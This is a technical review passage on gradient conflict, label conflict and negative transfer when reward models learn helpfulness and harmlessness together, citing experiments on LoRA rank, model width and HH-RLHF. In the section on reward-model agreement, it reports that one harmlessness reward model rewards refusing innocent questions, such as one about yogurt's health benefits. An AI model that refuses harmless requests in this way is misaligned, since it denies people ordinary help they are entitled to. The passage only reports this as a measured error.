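Now suppose the encoder adds a coordinate, with weight *b*, that equals compliance for dangerous requests and its negative for innocent ones. The complying response outscores the refusal by 2(*a* + *b*) for the bomb and by 2(*a* − *b*) for the recipe. The gradients of these differences with respect to (*a*, *b*) are (2, 2) and (2, −2), which are at right angles. The cosine therefore goes from −1 to 0, and a small step for one comparison no longer affects the other. Added capacity may remove this kind of conflict by letting the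 encoder distinguish the inputs, but it can't remove the conflict that arises when a shared head is trained on opposite labels for the same pair.

The gradient of a batch depends on both the criterion being rated and the examples in the batch. With HelpSteer's ratings, a researcher could compare the gradients for helpfulness and verbosity on the same responses and then on different ones. HH-RLHF doesn't allow this, so the cosine between gradients from its subsets reflects the difference in prompts as well as the difference in criteria.

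Computing two objectives' gradients on different inputs can hide how the objectives are related. In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) trained networks to predict several properties of molecules and checked whether pairs of properties with a higher gradient cosine also had more strongly correlated measured values (label correlation). On a data set that labels every molecule for 27 side effects, gradient cosine and label correlation had a correlation of 0.94. When they reduced the share of molecules that two properties had in common to below 30%, the correlation between them fell below 0.25.

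Gradients from entirely separate samples can carry information about how two tasks are related, although Zhang and Cheng argue that they carry none. Two random halves of one data set share no examples, but their gradients have the same expected value, so with large enough batches the two gradients would align. Zhang and Cheng also estimate that half of the decline came from the property correlations, which become unstable when two properties have few molecules in common. Their result is a good reason to distrust a cosine measured across HH-RLHF's subsets, but the 30% threshold may not apply to text.

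### What a sound measurement needs

A training batch contains a small sample of the comparisons, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the average gradient. If the noise is independent between batches and much larger than the average gradient, the inner product of two batches' gradients will be negative about half the time, even when both batches contain only helpfulness comparisons. A conflict rate of 45% between helpfulness and harmlessness would therefore be little evidence that the two objectives conflict, unless the rate between two helpfulness batches were much lower.

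Every measurement of gradient conflict between objectives needs a baseline measured between two independent batches of the same objective. *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (2019) includes such a baseline and finds less conflict between examples of one task than between tasks. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) compares gradient cosines between training examples with those between tasks.

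The baseline also shows how much noise shrinks the cosine. Suppose the noise in each batch is three times as long as the average gradient. Two batches of the same objective then have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1, rather than 1. If the average gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness have a cosine of −0.5, the cosine between a batch of each will be about −0.05. Dividing this by the baseline of 0.1 recovers the −0.5. With batches nine times as large, the baseline would be 0.5 and the measured cosine −0.25, so cosines from experiments with different batch sizes can't be compared without their baselines.

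Noise can make a useful gradient look harmful. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) tested a rule that adds a second loss to the main one only when their gradients don't conflict. In one experiment, the second loss trained the model to imitate a perfect teacher for the same task. The rule did worse than always adding the second loss, which Du and colleagues attribute to noise in the gradients. In later experiments with Atari games, they smoothed the cosine similarity between the gradients with a running average in which each new measurement had a weight of 0.1%.

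Having many parameters does not by itself explain a cosine near zero. Random vectors tend towards right angles as the number of dimensions grows, but when Du and colleagues simulated noisy copies of one vector, the cosine between copies did not fall towards zero in high dimensions, because the noise largely cancelled in the inner product.

The choice of layers also affects the result. Suppose one layer has a single weight with gradients of 3 and 3 for the two objectives, and another has a single weight with gradients of 1 and −1. Treating both layers as one vector gives a cosine of 0.8, but averaging the layers' separate cosines gives 0. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) found that conflicts in image models behaved differently across layers and learning rates. Separate heads should be left out of the calculation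 because they lengthen the gradients but add nothing to the inner product, which pulls the cosine towards zero.

Gradient norms also affect how stable the cosine is, because a small disturbance can greatly change the direction of a very short gradient. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports this instability in simulated electrical networks that learned one task and then another. The cosines varied most for moderately similar tasks, partly because one gradient could be very small near a compromise between the two tasks.

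The same two losses can align at one stage of training and conflict at another. Du and colleagues illustrate this with the losses (θ − 10)² and θ². At θ = −20, increasing θ lowers both losses, so the cosine between their gradients is 1. At θ = 5, increasing θ lowers the first loss but raises the second, so the cosine is −1.

The sum of these two losses is also lowest at θ = 5. At any minimum of a sum of two losses, the gradients add up to zero, so either both are zero or they are exactly opposite. Conflict late in training can therefore mean that the model has reached the best compromise.

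Published measurements differ in when conflict appears. *ORPG* (2026) describes training a language model with rewards for usefulness and harmlessness. The average cosine was positive through most of training, and with the full method, conflicts appeared only late. In *TRINITY* (2026), a paper on finding highlights in videos, the cosine was negative early and then settled near zero. Measuring at a single checkpoint could have given the opposite impression in either case.

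Comparing trained models measures something different from comparing gradients. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each preference as a difference between the parameters of trained language models and finds a moderate positive cosine between helpfulness and harmlessness. These differences reflect whole training runs, so they can be aligned even if the gradients conflicted at many individual steps.

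### Whether conflict predicts a loss of accuracy

Many methods for training on several objectives assume that gradient conflict causes negative transfer, which is lower accuracy on an objective after joint training than after training on it alone. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with a small image-recognition network. They chose one type of image, such as paintings, as the target and mixed the other types into a second training task. Starting from the same partly trained model, they made one update on both tasks and, separately, one update on the target alone, then compared how much each update improved the target on validation data.

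The gradient cosine and this difference were not strongly correlated. Negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients were highly consistent. Measuring one update doesn't show how effects build up over training, but the cosine should predict best there because it describes a single step. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the difference between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. A conflicting gradient slows the fall in training loss, but it can reduce overfitting.

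Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is an example of a helpful conflict. Suppose a reward head already ranks every training pair correctly. Scaling up its weights would widen every score gap and lower the Bradley–Terry loss, but weight decay shrinks them. The two gradients on the head therefore always conflict, yet developers routinely use weight decay because it can improve accuracy on new data. Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiment with this kind of penalty as the second task and saw a similar pattern.

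In one study, negative transfer was more likely when the second task moved the training data further from the target's test data. For paintings, a small weight on the other images helped and a large one hurt. For quick sketches, every weight tested hurt. HH-RLHF's subsets contain different kinds of prompts, so adding harmlessness comparisons could lower accuracy on helpfulness in the same way, even without gradient conflict.

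Other experiments support a link between conflict and negative transfer. Du and colleagues trained an image network to recognise two classes at once. The cosine was higher for similar classes, such as two kinds of multihulled boat. For dissimilar classes, such as a traffic light and a python, the cosine was mostly negative and joint training reduced accuracy. In the simulated electrical networks, forgetting of the first task increased as the gradients became more opposed.

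Zhang and Cheng provide the strongest recent evidence for the link. They trained models on pairs of molecular properties and found a correlation of 0.71 between the gradient cosine and the benefit of joint training. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and those below 0.02 lost 1.8%. But both cut-offs are above zero, so the results don't establish that harm begins where the gradients start to conflict. They might instead reflect how much the two properties have in common.

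Negative transfer can also occur without measurable conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), joint training reduced accuracy although the mean cosine between the gradients for hardness and electrical resistivity was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. The spread is 140 times the mean, so the negative sign is weak evidence for the possible slight conflict suggested in the paper. Unequal amounts of data are a more likely cause of the lost accuracy. The share of variation in hardness that the model explained fell from 87% with 5,000 resistivity samples to 76% with 25,000.

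Royer and colleagues found that joint training tended to do better relative to separate training as their image models grew. Model size had little effect on gradient conflict, so something other than the amount of conflict must explain the improvement. In *PiKE* (2025), conflicts were rare in multilingual language models with 270 million parameters, and removing the conflicting part of each gradient worked about as well as simply mixing the data.

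None of these experiments used reward models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on both objectives often do worse than those trained on one, but it infers interference from neurons' activations, not gradients. A direct test would train the same encoder on helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone and both together, and record the gradient cosines throughout training. If gradient conflict is the cause, removing the conflicting part of the gradient should restore the lost accuracy, and removing an equal amount at random should not.

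### Measuring label conflict before training

With ratings like those in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, researchers can estimate label conflict by counting the response pairs that two dimensions rank in opposite order, without computing gradients. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples. They count a conflict when one dimension and the overall preference favour different responses. If the overall preference follows the average of the dimensions and there are no ties, such a conflict occurs exactly when at least two dimensions disagree.

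For comparisons such as those in HH-RLHF, labels on the other dimensions have to come from a model. Zhang and colleagues train a small reward model for each dimension and use it to score comparisons labelled for the others. They rescale each score gap (chosen minus rejected) to lie between −1 and 1, add up the gaps for the other dimensions and reverse the sign. For example, if the response chosen for helpfulness has gaps of −0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 on three other dimensions, the result is 0.6. A positive value indicates that the other dimensions, on balance, favour the rejected response.

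These estimates depend on the quality of the reward models behind them. If all the models score longer responses higher, their scores will agree because of length, and this agreement will hide real conflicts. Zhang and colleagues therefore balance the training data by length and add a length correction to the loss. They also attribute conflicts mainly to poor data and keep only the comparisons with the least conflict. For helpfulness and harmlessness, that could remove the comparisons that record a real trade-off.

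In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured disagreement between pairs of reward models directly. They generated responses with a language model trained for neither objective, scored each response with both reward models and counted how often the two models ordered a pair of responses the same way. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models are versions of GPT-2 large (about 0.8 billion parameters) trained on the corresponding parts of HH-RLHF. In the table, chance agreement is 50%, and the rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

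| Prompts | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails (mostly harmful requests) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit posts to summarise | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |

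Random errors can't explain an agreement of 26%. Suppose two reward models each order 73% of pairs correctly, a typical accuracy on HH-RLHF, and make independent errors. The models would agree on about 61% of pairs if the two objectives never conflicted, and about 39% if they always did. Independent errors therefore move agreement towards 50%, but the measured figure is far below that.

A systematic error could explain part of the low agreement. Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness model rewards refusing even innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while another harmlessness model penalises such refusals. A helpfulness model would presumably score them low, so it would disagree with the first harmlessness model even where there is no real trade-off. But agreement is just as low on BeaverTails, where refusing is usually right, so this error probably doesn't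 explain all of it.

Lee and colleagues don't say whether the two responses in each pair answer the same prompt. If they don't, the figures mix label conflict with differences between prompts. Comparing scores across prompts is also unreliable, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the general level of scores for each prompt.

How often two objectives prefer the same response to a prompt could give a rough forecast of gradient conflict. This forecast assumes that both objectives share one head that initially predicts 50% for every pair, that every pair's gradient has the same length, and that gradients from different pairs are orthogonal. The cosine between the two objectives' gradients on the same set of pairs then equals the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Agreement of 26% would give a cosine of −0.48, and 43.6% would give −0.13. A measured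 cosine well below the forecast would suggest that gradients from different pairs also conflict, and a better encoder might reduce this part of the conflict.

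## How model size and vector width change interference

A better encoder may reduce the gradient conflict that comes from different inputs. In practice, a better encoder is often a larger one, and a reward model can be larger in several ways. Its pooled representation can be wider, which gives a linear head more coordinates to use. Its encoder can have more parameters, which allows more computation before it produces that representation. Fine-tuning can also change more of those parameters. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, whereas low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the encoder and trains only a small correction to some of its weight matrices.

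The correction to a *d* × *d* matrix is the product of a *d* × *r* matrix and an *r* × *d* matrix, so it has 2*dr* trainable parameters instead of *d*². Developers choose the rank *r*. BERT-base, for example, has 12 layers and a width of 768. Adapters on two matrices per layer have about 37,000 trainable parameters at rank 1 and about 2.4 million at rank 64. The pooled vector has 768 coordinates at both ranks.

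### Too little shared capacity and too much

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, analysed a simple network with a shared matrix that compresses each input to *r* coordinates and a separate linear head for each task. The best solution for each task is a single direction in the input space. If *r* is at least the number of tasks, the shared matrix can preserve every task's direction, and each head reaches the same solution as it would alone, so joint training neither helps nor harms.

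Suppose two tasks have to share one coordinate. If their best directions are nearly the same, the coordinate can serve both, and a task with few examples benefits from the other's data. If the directions are at right angles, a coordinate that preserves one loses the other. A coordinate halfway between them would explain half the variation in each task's labels, assuming noise-free labels and inputs that vary equally in all directions. Wu, Zhang and Ré therefore recommend limiting shared capacity enough to force tasks to share, but not so much that they interfere.

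Their test on real text supports this only weakly. They trained a small recurrent network on six sentence-classification tasks, first separately and then jointly, and varied its output width from 5 to 500. The best widths for the separate models added up to 1,205, while the joint model did best at 100. They take this as confirmation that the joint model needs less capacity than the separate models combined. But they tried no joint width above 500, so the best joint width they found had to be below 1,205.

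Joint training raised accuracy on four tasks and lowered it on two: judging whether a sentence is subjective (from 91.5% to 89.5%) and classifying questions by type (from 85.7% to 78.7%). Only the four tasks that improved involve positive or negative sentiment. The largest gain, from 76.4% to 96.0% on movie reviews, is suspect because another of the six data sets draws its sentences from the same reviews, so the joint model may have been trained on some of the test sentences.

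This theory, which covers a single shared layer, predicts neither interference nor transfer for a reward model with two preference dimensions and 576 coordinates. But the preference dimensions also share the many layers that compute those coordinates, and they can interfere with each other there.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, measures capacity in bits instead of coordinates and proves that

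$$\sum_{t} I(Z;Y_t)\;\le\; C+\mathrm{TC}(Y)$$

Here *I*(*Z*;*Y*ₜ) is the information that the shared vector *Z* carries about the label for task *t*, and *C* is the most information that *Z* can carry about its input. TC(*Y*), the total correlation, measures how much the labels overlap. Two yes/no labels that are each as unpredictable as a coin toss hold one bit each. If they are independent, their total correlation is zero, and *Z* must carry two bits to predict both perfectly. If they always agree, their total correlation is one bit, and *Z* needs to carry only one.

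Labels that always *disagree* also have a total correlation of one bit. If the more helpful response were always the more harmful one, a vector that captured helpfulness would also capture harmlessness, and the second head would only have to reverse the sign. So with separate heads, label conflict takes up no extra capacity in the vector.

Khan concludes that adding unrelated tasks without adding capacity must eventually cause negative transfer. If capacity means storage, small reward models are far from that point. Nineteen independent yes/no labels need 19 bits, while 576 numbers of 16 bits each can store 9,216 bits. This comparison doesn't account for whether a linear head can read the labels, but like the count of coordinates, it makes a lack of room an unlikely explanation for interference.

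Khan uses LoRA rank as a practical measure of *C*, which is questionable because rank limits how much fine-tuning can change the encoder, not how many bits the vector holds. Even at rank 1, the vector still contains most of what the frozen encoder put there. Khan also treats as interference any dependence between labels that remains after conditioning on the vector. But if the same lenient annotator rates both helpfulness and correctness, the two ratings will stay correlated however good the vector is.

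### Four tasks trained in pairs

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, varied the width of a tiny network and measured whether a task's answers depended on the task trained alongside it. Each input is four bits. The four tasks are to copy the first bit, copy the third bit, say whether the first two bits differ, and say whether the last two differ. The two comparison tasks are harder because they require a non-linear function.

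They paired each task on the first two bits with each task on the last two, making four pairs, and trained a separate network on each pair. Each network has one shared hidden layer of 1 to 20 units and one output per task. They repeated the training with 100 random seeds at every width.

To compare the networks, they score each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. For each pair, *E* is the average product of the two scores over all 16 possible inputs. It is 1 if the two tasks are always right or wrong together, and −1 if exactly one of them is right every time. Their statistic *S* adds *E* for three of the pairs and subtracts it for the pair with two comparison tasks:

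$$S=E_{\text{copy,copy}}+E_{\text{copy,compare}}+E_{\text{compare,copy}}-E_{\text{compare,compare}}$$

Suppose that no task's answers depend on its partner. Each input then has one score for each task: *a*₁ and *a*₂ for copying and comparing in the first half, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the same tasks in the second half. The input contributes

$$a_1(b_1+b_2)+a_2(b_1-b_2)$$

to *S*. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, it is the other way round. Every input therefore contributes 2 or −2, and the average can't exceed 2. An *S* above 2 means that at least one task's pattern of right and wrong answers changed with its partner.

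The table shows the mean of *S* and the accuracy on the comparison tasks, in percent. The last column is the share of runs whose average loss came close to zero.

| Hidden units | *S* | Comparing, with a copying partner | Comparing, with a comparing partner | Runs near zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 52 | 62–64 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.74 | 74 | 76 | 0% |
| 3 | 2.31 | 95–96 | 86–88 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.04 | 99 | 98 | 53% |
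| 5 | 2.01 | 100 | 100 | 95% |
| 6 | 2.00 | 100 | 100 | 99% |
| 7–20 | 2.00 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

With three hidden units, the network usually learns to compare bits if its other task is easy, but does clearly worse if it has to make two comparisons. The values of *E* are 1.00, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.53, so *S* peaks at 2.31. With seven or more units, every run solves every pair and *S* is exactly 2.

### What a high S leaves open

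*S* compares separately trained networks. Wu, Zhao and colleagues point out that a single network with all four outputs would give each task one answer per input, so its *S* could never exceed 2. They also acknowledge that a value above 2 could mean either that the network is too small to learn both tasks, or that it is large enough but training reaches different solutions with different partners.

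The results at width 4 support the second explanation. Four units are enough in principle, because two units can compare two bits. One computes their sum and the other computes how far the sum exceeds 1. The sum minus twice the excess is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Training found near-perfect solutions in 53% of runs but got stuck in the other 47%, even though the capacity was the same. Extra units may therefore help partly by making good solutions easier to find. If a small reward model loses accuracy in joint training, a different learning rate or a few more random seeds might recover some of it without a larger encoder.

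A low *S* doesn't rule out interference either. With one hidden unit, the copying tasks reach 97–98% accuracy when paired with a comparison task but only 72% and 78% when paired with each other. This is one of the largest partner effects in the experiment, yet *S* is about zero. Networks trained on each task alone would have shown the interference more clearly than these accuracies do, but Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained none.

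They also measured the cosine between the two tasks' gradients on the hidden layer. Averaged over all pairs and all of training, it was lowest, about −0.81, at width 3, where *S* peaked. It generally rose towards zero with more units but stayed negative even when every run succeeded. Conflict at width 3 may not have caused the poor accuracy, because the low average could be largely a result of runs getting stuck. Training stopped early if the loss became tiny and otherwise continued for up to 20,000 passes through the data. Stuck runs therefore contributed many measurements near a minimum of the summed loss, where the two gradients on the shared layer must cancel.

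Widening this network also adds seven parameters per hidden unit, so the experiment doesn't separate width from size. A second experiment, with image networks that read two handwritten digits, also varied depth. With four shared layers and a base width of 32 channels, the networks identified each digit with 62–65% accuracy when they had to identify both, and with about 99% accuracy when the other task was only a yes/no question about the second digit. *S* was 2.96 with four layers. Adding a fifth layer at the same base width raised every accuracy to 100% and lowered *S* to 2.00.

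### More trainable parameters at the same width

The language-model experiments are closer to a reward model because they start from a pretrained encoder. Wu, Zhao and colleagues froze BERT-base and trained LoRA adapters on pairs of tasks chosen from sentiment, paraphrase detection, commonsense questions and MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. They varied the adapters' rank from 1 to 64 and kept the encoder and the width of its vector the same. The table shows accuracy on MathQA, in percent, with each of the two tasks it was paired with.

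| LoRA rank | MathQA, trained with sentiment | MathQA, trained with commonsense | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 45.7 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 70.2 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 2.02 |
| 16 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 2.00 |
| 32 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 1.99 |
| 64 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 2.00 |

At rank 1, changing the partner from sentiment to commonsense lowers MathQA accuracy by 17.7 points. The difference is gone by rank 16, when the adapters have about 590,000 trainable parameters. The vector had 768 coordinates at every rank, so its width was not the limiting factor. *S* is again a poor measure of the effect's size, since it peaks at rank 2 while the accuracy gap is largest at rank 1.

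Interference also depended on the tasks. When all four were paraphrase detection in different languages, switching the partner changed accuracy by less than one point, even at rank 1, and *S* never exceeded 2.

Interference also occurred in a large model, Qwen3-8B. With a rank-1 adapter, it reached 67.8% on competition mathematics when it also learned reading comprehension, but 61.8% when it also learned logical reasoning. By rank 16, the two scores were nearly equal. A large reward model with a very small adapter might therefore suffer interference that a smaller, fully fine-tuned one avoids.

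All of these accuracies are on training examples. BERT-base saw at most 3,000 examples per task and went through them 200 times, so it almost certainly reached 99% on mathematical word problems by memorising the answers. The experiment shows two tasks competing for the capacity to memorise answers. Developers of reward models care about accuracy on unseen comparisons, which more trainable parameters can also reduce through overfitting.

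Gradient conflict did not consistently follow the accuracies. In Qwen3-8B, the conflict rate generally fell as the rank rose. In BERT, it tended to rise for commonsense questions paired with MathQA, even as the accuracy gap closed. Wu, Zhao and colleagues explain that the gradient cosines moved closer to zero, so more were slightly negative although strong conflicts became rarer.

None of these models is a reward model. Each task has its own output and correct answers, so no two tasks give opposite labels to one shared score. The results apply to competition between different inputs or heads, which more capacity can reduce, but not to opposite labels for a single head, which conflict in an encoder of any size.

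### Overlapping parameters in narrow models

Another way to look for competition is to check whether two tasks change the same parameters. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (Seo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that move through crowds. Starting from one pretrained model, the researchers fine-tuned one copy to predict where people will walk and another to plan the robot's own path. In each copy, they marked the half of the parameters that had changed most. To measure the overlap, they divided the number of parameters marked in both copies by the number marked in at least one.

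This overlap was 41–42% in models with widths of 32 to 128, and 34–35% at widths of 256 and 512. Two unrelated tasks would produce an overlap of about 33%, because two random halves of the parameters have 25% of all parameters in common and cover 75% between them. The overlap is therefore close to chance in the wide models and clearly above it in the narrow ones.

In a separate comparison of model sizes, the overlap fell from 42.6% at 0.87 million parameters to 36.9% at 7.04 million. Seo and colleagues describe this as a mild decrease that leaves the overlap high. However, the excess over chance fell from 9.3 percentage points to 3.6.

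Two tasks can use the same parameters without interfering, because sharing a parameter helps both tasks if they require changing it in the same direction. Seo and colleagues also compared models trained separately, so their figures show which parameters each task uses when a model is trained on that task alone. Joint training might divide the parameters differently.

### What a 400-million-parameter reward model can do

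Pan provides the closest comparison of separate and joint training in small reward models. Pan used two ModernBERT encoders, with 150 and 400 million parameters, and trained a specialist for each of three domains (chat, reasoning and safety) and one 400-million-parameter model on all the data. The fill-in-the-blank format places an instruction such as "Which response is safer?" before the two responses.

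Pan searched for a good learning rate, instruction and number of frozen layers for each model. Pan also tried DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the length and direction of weight vectors separately. Pan trained each model on its data once. The table shows the accuracy of these models and two reward models from other developers on RewardBench, in percent. Because Pan's models see both responses at once, only the first three rows are directly comparable.

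| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Pan's joint model | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Pan's specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |

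The joint model scores 7.8 points lower than the same-size specialists on chat, 14.5 lower on reasoning and 10.1 lower on safety. Even the 150-million-parameter specialists have a higher average than the joint model. These gaps could come from severe negative transfer, but they could also come from other differences between the models. The three same-size specialists have 1.2 billion parameters in total. The reasoning specialist, unlike the joint model, used DoRA. Each specialist also had its own hyperparameters, while the joint model had to use one set for everything.

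Unequal amounts of data are a less convincing explanation. Chat made up about 65% of the 279,000 comparisons, which would be expected to favor chat over the other domains, but the joint model lost accuracy on chat too. The domains are also not preference dimensions. Pan counts all of HH-RLHF as chat data, so the chat specialist learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

Pan concludes that different domains benefit from different ways of fine-tuning. The evidence is strongest for reasoning, where the best model used DoRA at both sizes. The number of frozen layers shows no consistent pattern. The best 400-million-parameter chat model froze 26 of its 28 layers, while the best 150-million-parameter one froze 2 of 22. The order of the domains also changes between the two sizes, so some of these choices may be due to chance in the search. Pan leaves testing each technique separately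 to future work.

The chat result at least shows that training fewer parameters need not hurt on unseen data, unlike in the memorisation experiments with BERT. Size also isn't the only limit on a small encoder, since training the model on ordinary conversations first raised its chat accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9%. But when Pan averaged the specialists' weights to combine them, no resulting model did well in all three domains.

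### Small encoders on a harder test

Strong results on RewardBench may not carry over to *RewardBench 2*. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the newer test from unpublished human prompts and found that models score about 20 points lower on it. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases in six subsets. Outside the Ties subset, each case has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing would score about 25%.

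EvalForge's model card, *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, reports results for two small encoders that score each response separately. EvalForge trained and tested the smaller one, and it attributes the results for the larger one, the OpenAssistant model in Pan's comparison, to the official leaderboard.

| Subset | 184 million parameters | 435 million parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
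| Factuality | 28.8 | 38.5 | 9.7 |
| Focus | 15.8 | 27.7 | 11.9 |
| Math | 47.1 | 50.3 | 3.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 23.1 | 26.9 | 3.8 |
| Safety | 35.8 | 36.7 | 0.9 |
| Ties | 1.4 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Average | 25.3 | 32.0 | 6.7 |

On the five subsets other than Ties, which uses a different metric, the models average 30.1% and 36.0%. EvalForge describes its own model as being at the level of random guessing, but this is too harsh because it relies on an average that includes Ties. The smaller model scores well above chance on mathematics and well below it on Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic. A score below chance suggests that the model gives higher scores to some feature of the wrong answers. This feature could be length, since the model favours long, elaborate responses, according to its card.

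Which of the two models scores higher depends on the test. On held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, the 184-million-parameter model scored 70.3% and the 435-million-parameter model 60.1%, but only the smaller one had trained on UltraFeedback. An earlier run of the smaller model, with a learning rate 2.5 times as high, scored 51.0%. The learning rate alone made a difference of 19 points, far more than the gap between the two sizes on either test.

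EvalForge notes that the strong leaderboard entries, which score between 61 and 84, are all decoder-based. This doesn't show that bidirectional encoders are unsuitable, because the decoders are also likely to be larger and trained on more recent data. The comparison also includes none of Pan's models, which use a newer encoder and a different format.

### Why accuracy by size does not isolate interference

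*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows the effect of size more clearly because its eight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, were trained on the same kind of data, a curated collection of 26 million comparisons. The 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model. The 8-billion-parameter model ranks first among open models on all seven. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes much of this performance to data curation.

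In the best-of-n tests, the family's 8-billion-parameter model still led its 0.6-billion-parameter model by 8.1 points on helpfulness and 6.7 on harmlessness. The gap was slightly smaller on harmlessness, although the probe results had suggested that small encoders are weakest there. There is no sign that the smaller model traded one objective for the other.

That pattern doesn't show whether the two objectives interfered, because every model in the family trained on the full mixture. Suppose a small reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together gets 70% on helpfulness, and a large one gets 80%. If training on helpfulness alone would give 71% and 81%, interference lowers accuracy by one point at either size, and the larger model is better at judging helpfulness. If those figures would instead be 79% and 81%, interference lowers the small model's accuracy by nine points and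 the large model's by only one, so reduced interference accounts for eight of the ten points gained.

Telling them apart requires comparing separate and joint training at every model size, with the same data for each objective in both. The share of trainable parameters must stay fixed, since the LoRA experiments showed large partner effects at low rank even in an 8-billion-parameter model. Each combination of size and objectives also needs several random seeds and its own learning-rate search. Otherwise a run that got stuck, as nearly half of those with four hidden units did, could be mistaken for a sign that the model was too small.

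## What happens when small reward models learn helpfulness and harmlessness together

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova compared separate and joint training in six small encoders, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2. They trained each encoder on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, and both together, using three random seeds per condition, for a total of 54 reward models. Each model outputs a single score and was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Fine-tuning could change every encoder weight, without the constraint of a low-rank adapter.

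### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The table shows percent accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons. Each specialist was trained on one objective and tested only on comparisons for that objective, while the joint model was tested on both kinds. If each specialist were used for its own kind of comparison, their combined accuracy on the mixed test set would fall between their individual accuracies, whatever the proportion of each kind. The last column therefore gives the joint model's shortfall against both the lower and the higher specialist accuracy.

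| Encoder | Parameters | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Joint model | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 4.3–5.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 3.1–3.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 4.4–7.4 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 5.9–6.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 3.7–4.2 |
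| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 0.6–1.4 |

Joint training on helpfulness and harmlessness lowered accuracy in all six encoders. This is the most direct evidence of negative transfer in small reward models, and it doesn't depend on the neuron analysis that Tanwar and Atanasova build on it.

In SmolLM2 the loss shrinks with size, from about 6 points to about 4, then about 1. This would be expected if the interference comes from different inputs, which a better encoder can tell apart. Bai and colleagues likewise found that larger preference models handled the mixture better, and that accuracy rose more regularly with size on either objective alone than on the mixture.

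GPT-2 doesn't follow the pattern, since its largest version loses at least as much as its smallest. But something probably went wrong in training GPT-2 large. It does worse than GPT-2 medium even when trained on helpfulness alone, with no second objective to interfere, and its joint runs varied far more between seeds than any other encoder's. Tanwar and Atanasova list a single learning rate for all their models, but a rate that suits one size can be wrong for another, and EvalForge's tests showed how much a poor choice can hurt a small encoder's performance. The GPT-2 results therefore neither confirm nor refute the trend in SmolLM2, which is based on only three sizes.

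A second concern is how much data each model was trained on. Tanwar and Atanasova give one data-set size, 161,000 comparisons, which is nearly all of HH-RLHF. They describe each specialist's data as a subset of the joint model's, but don't say whether they used the whole subset. If they did, the joint model was trained on everything that either specialist was, so a shortage of data can't explain its lower accuracy. But about 73% of its comparisons would then have concerned helpfulness, so training would have pushed its single score to fit helpfulness more than harmlessness.

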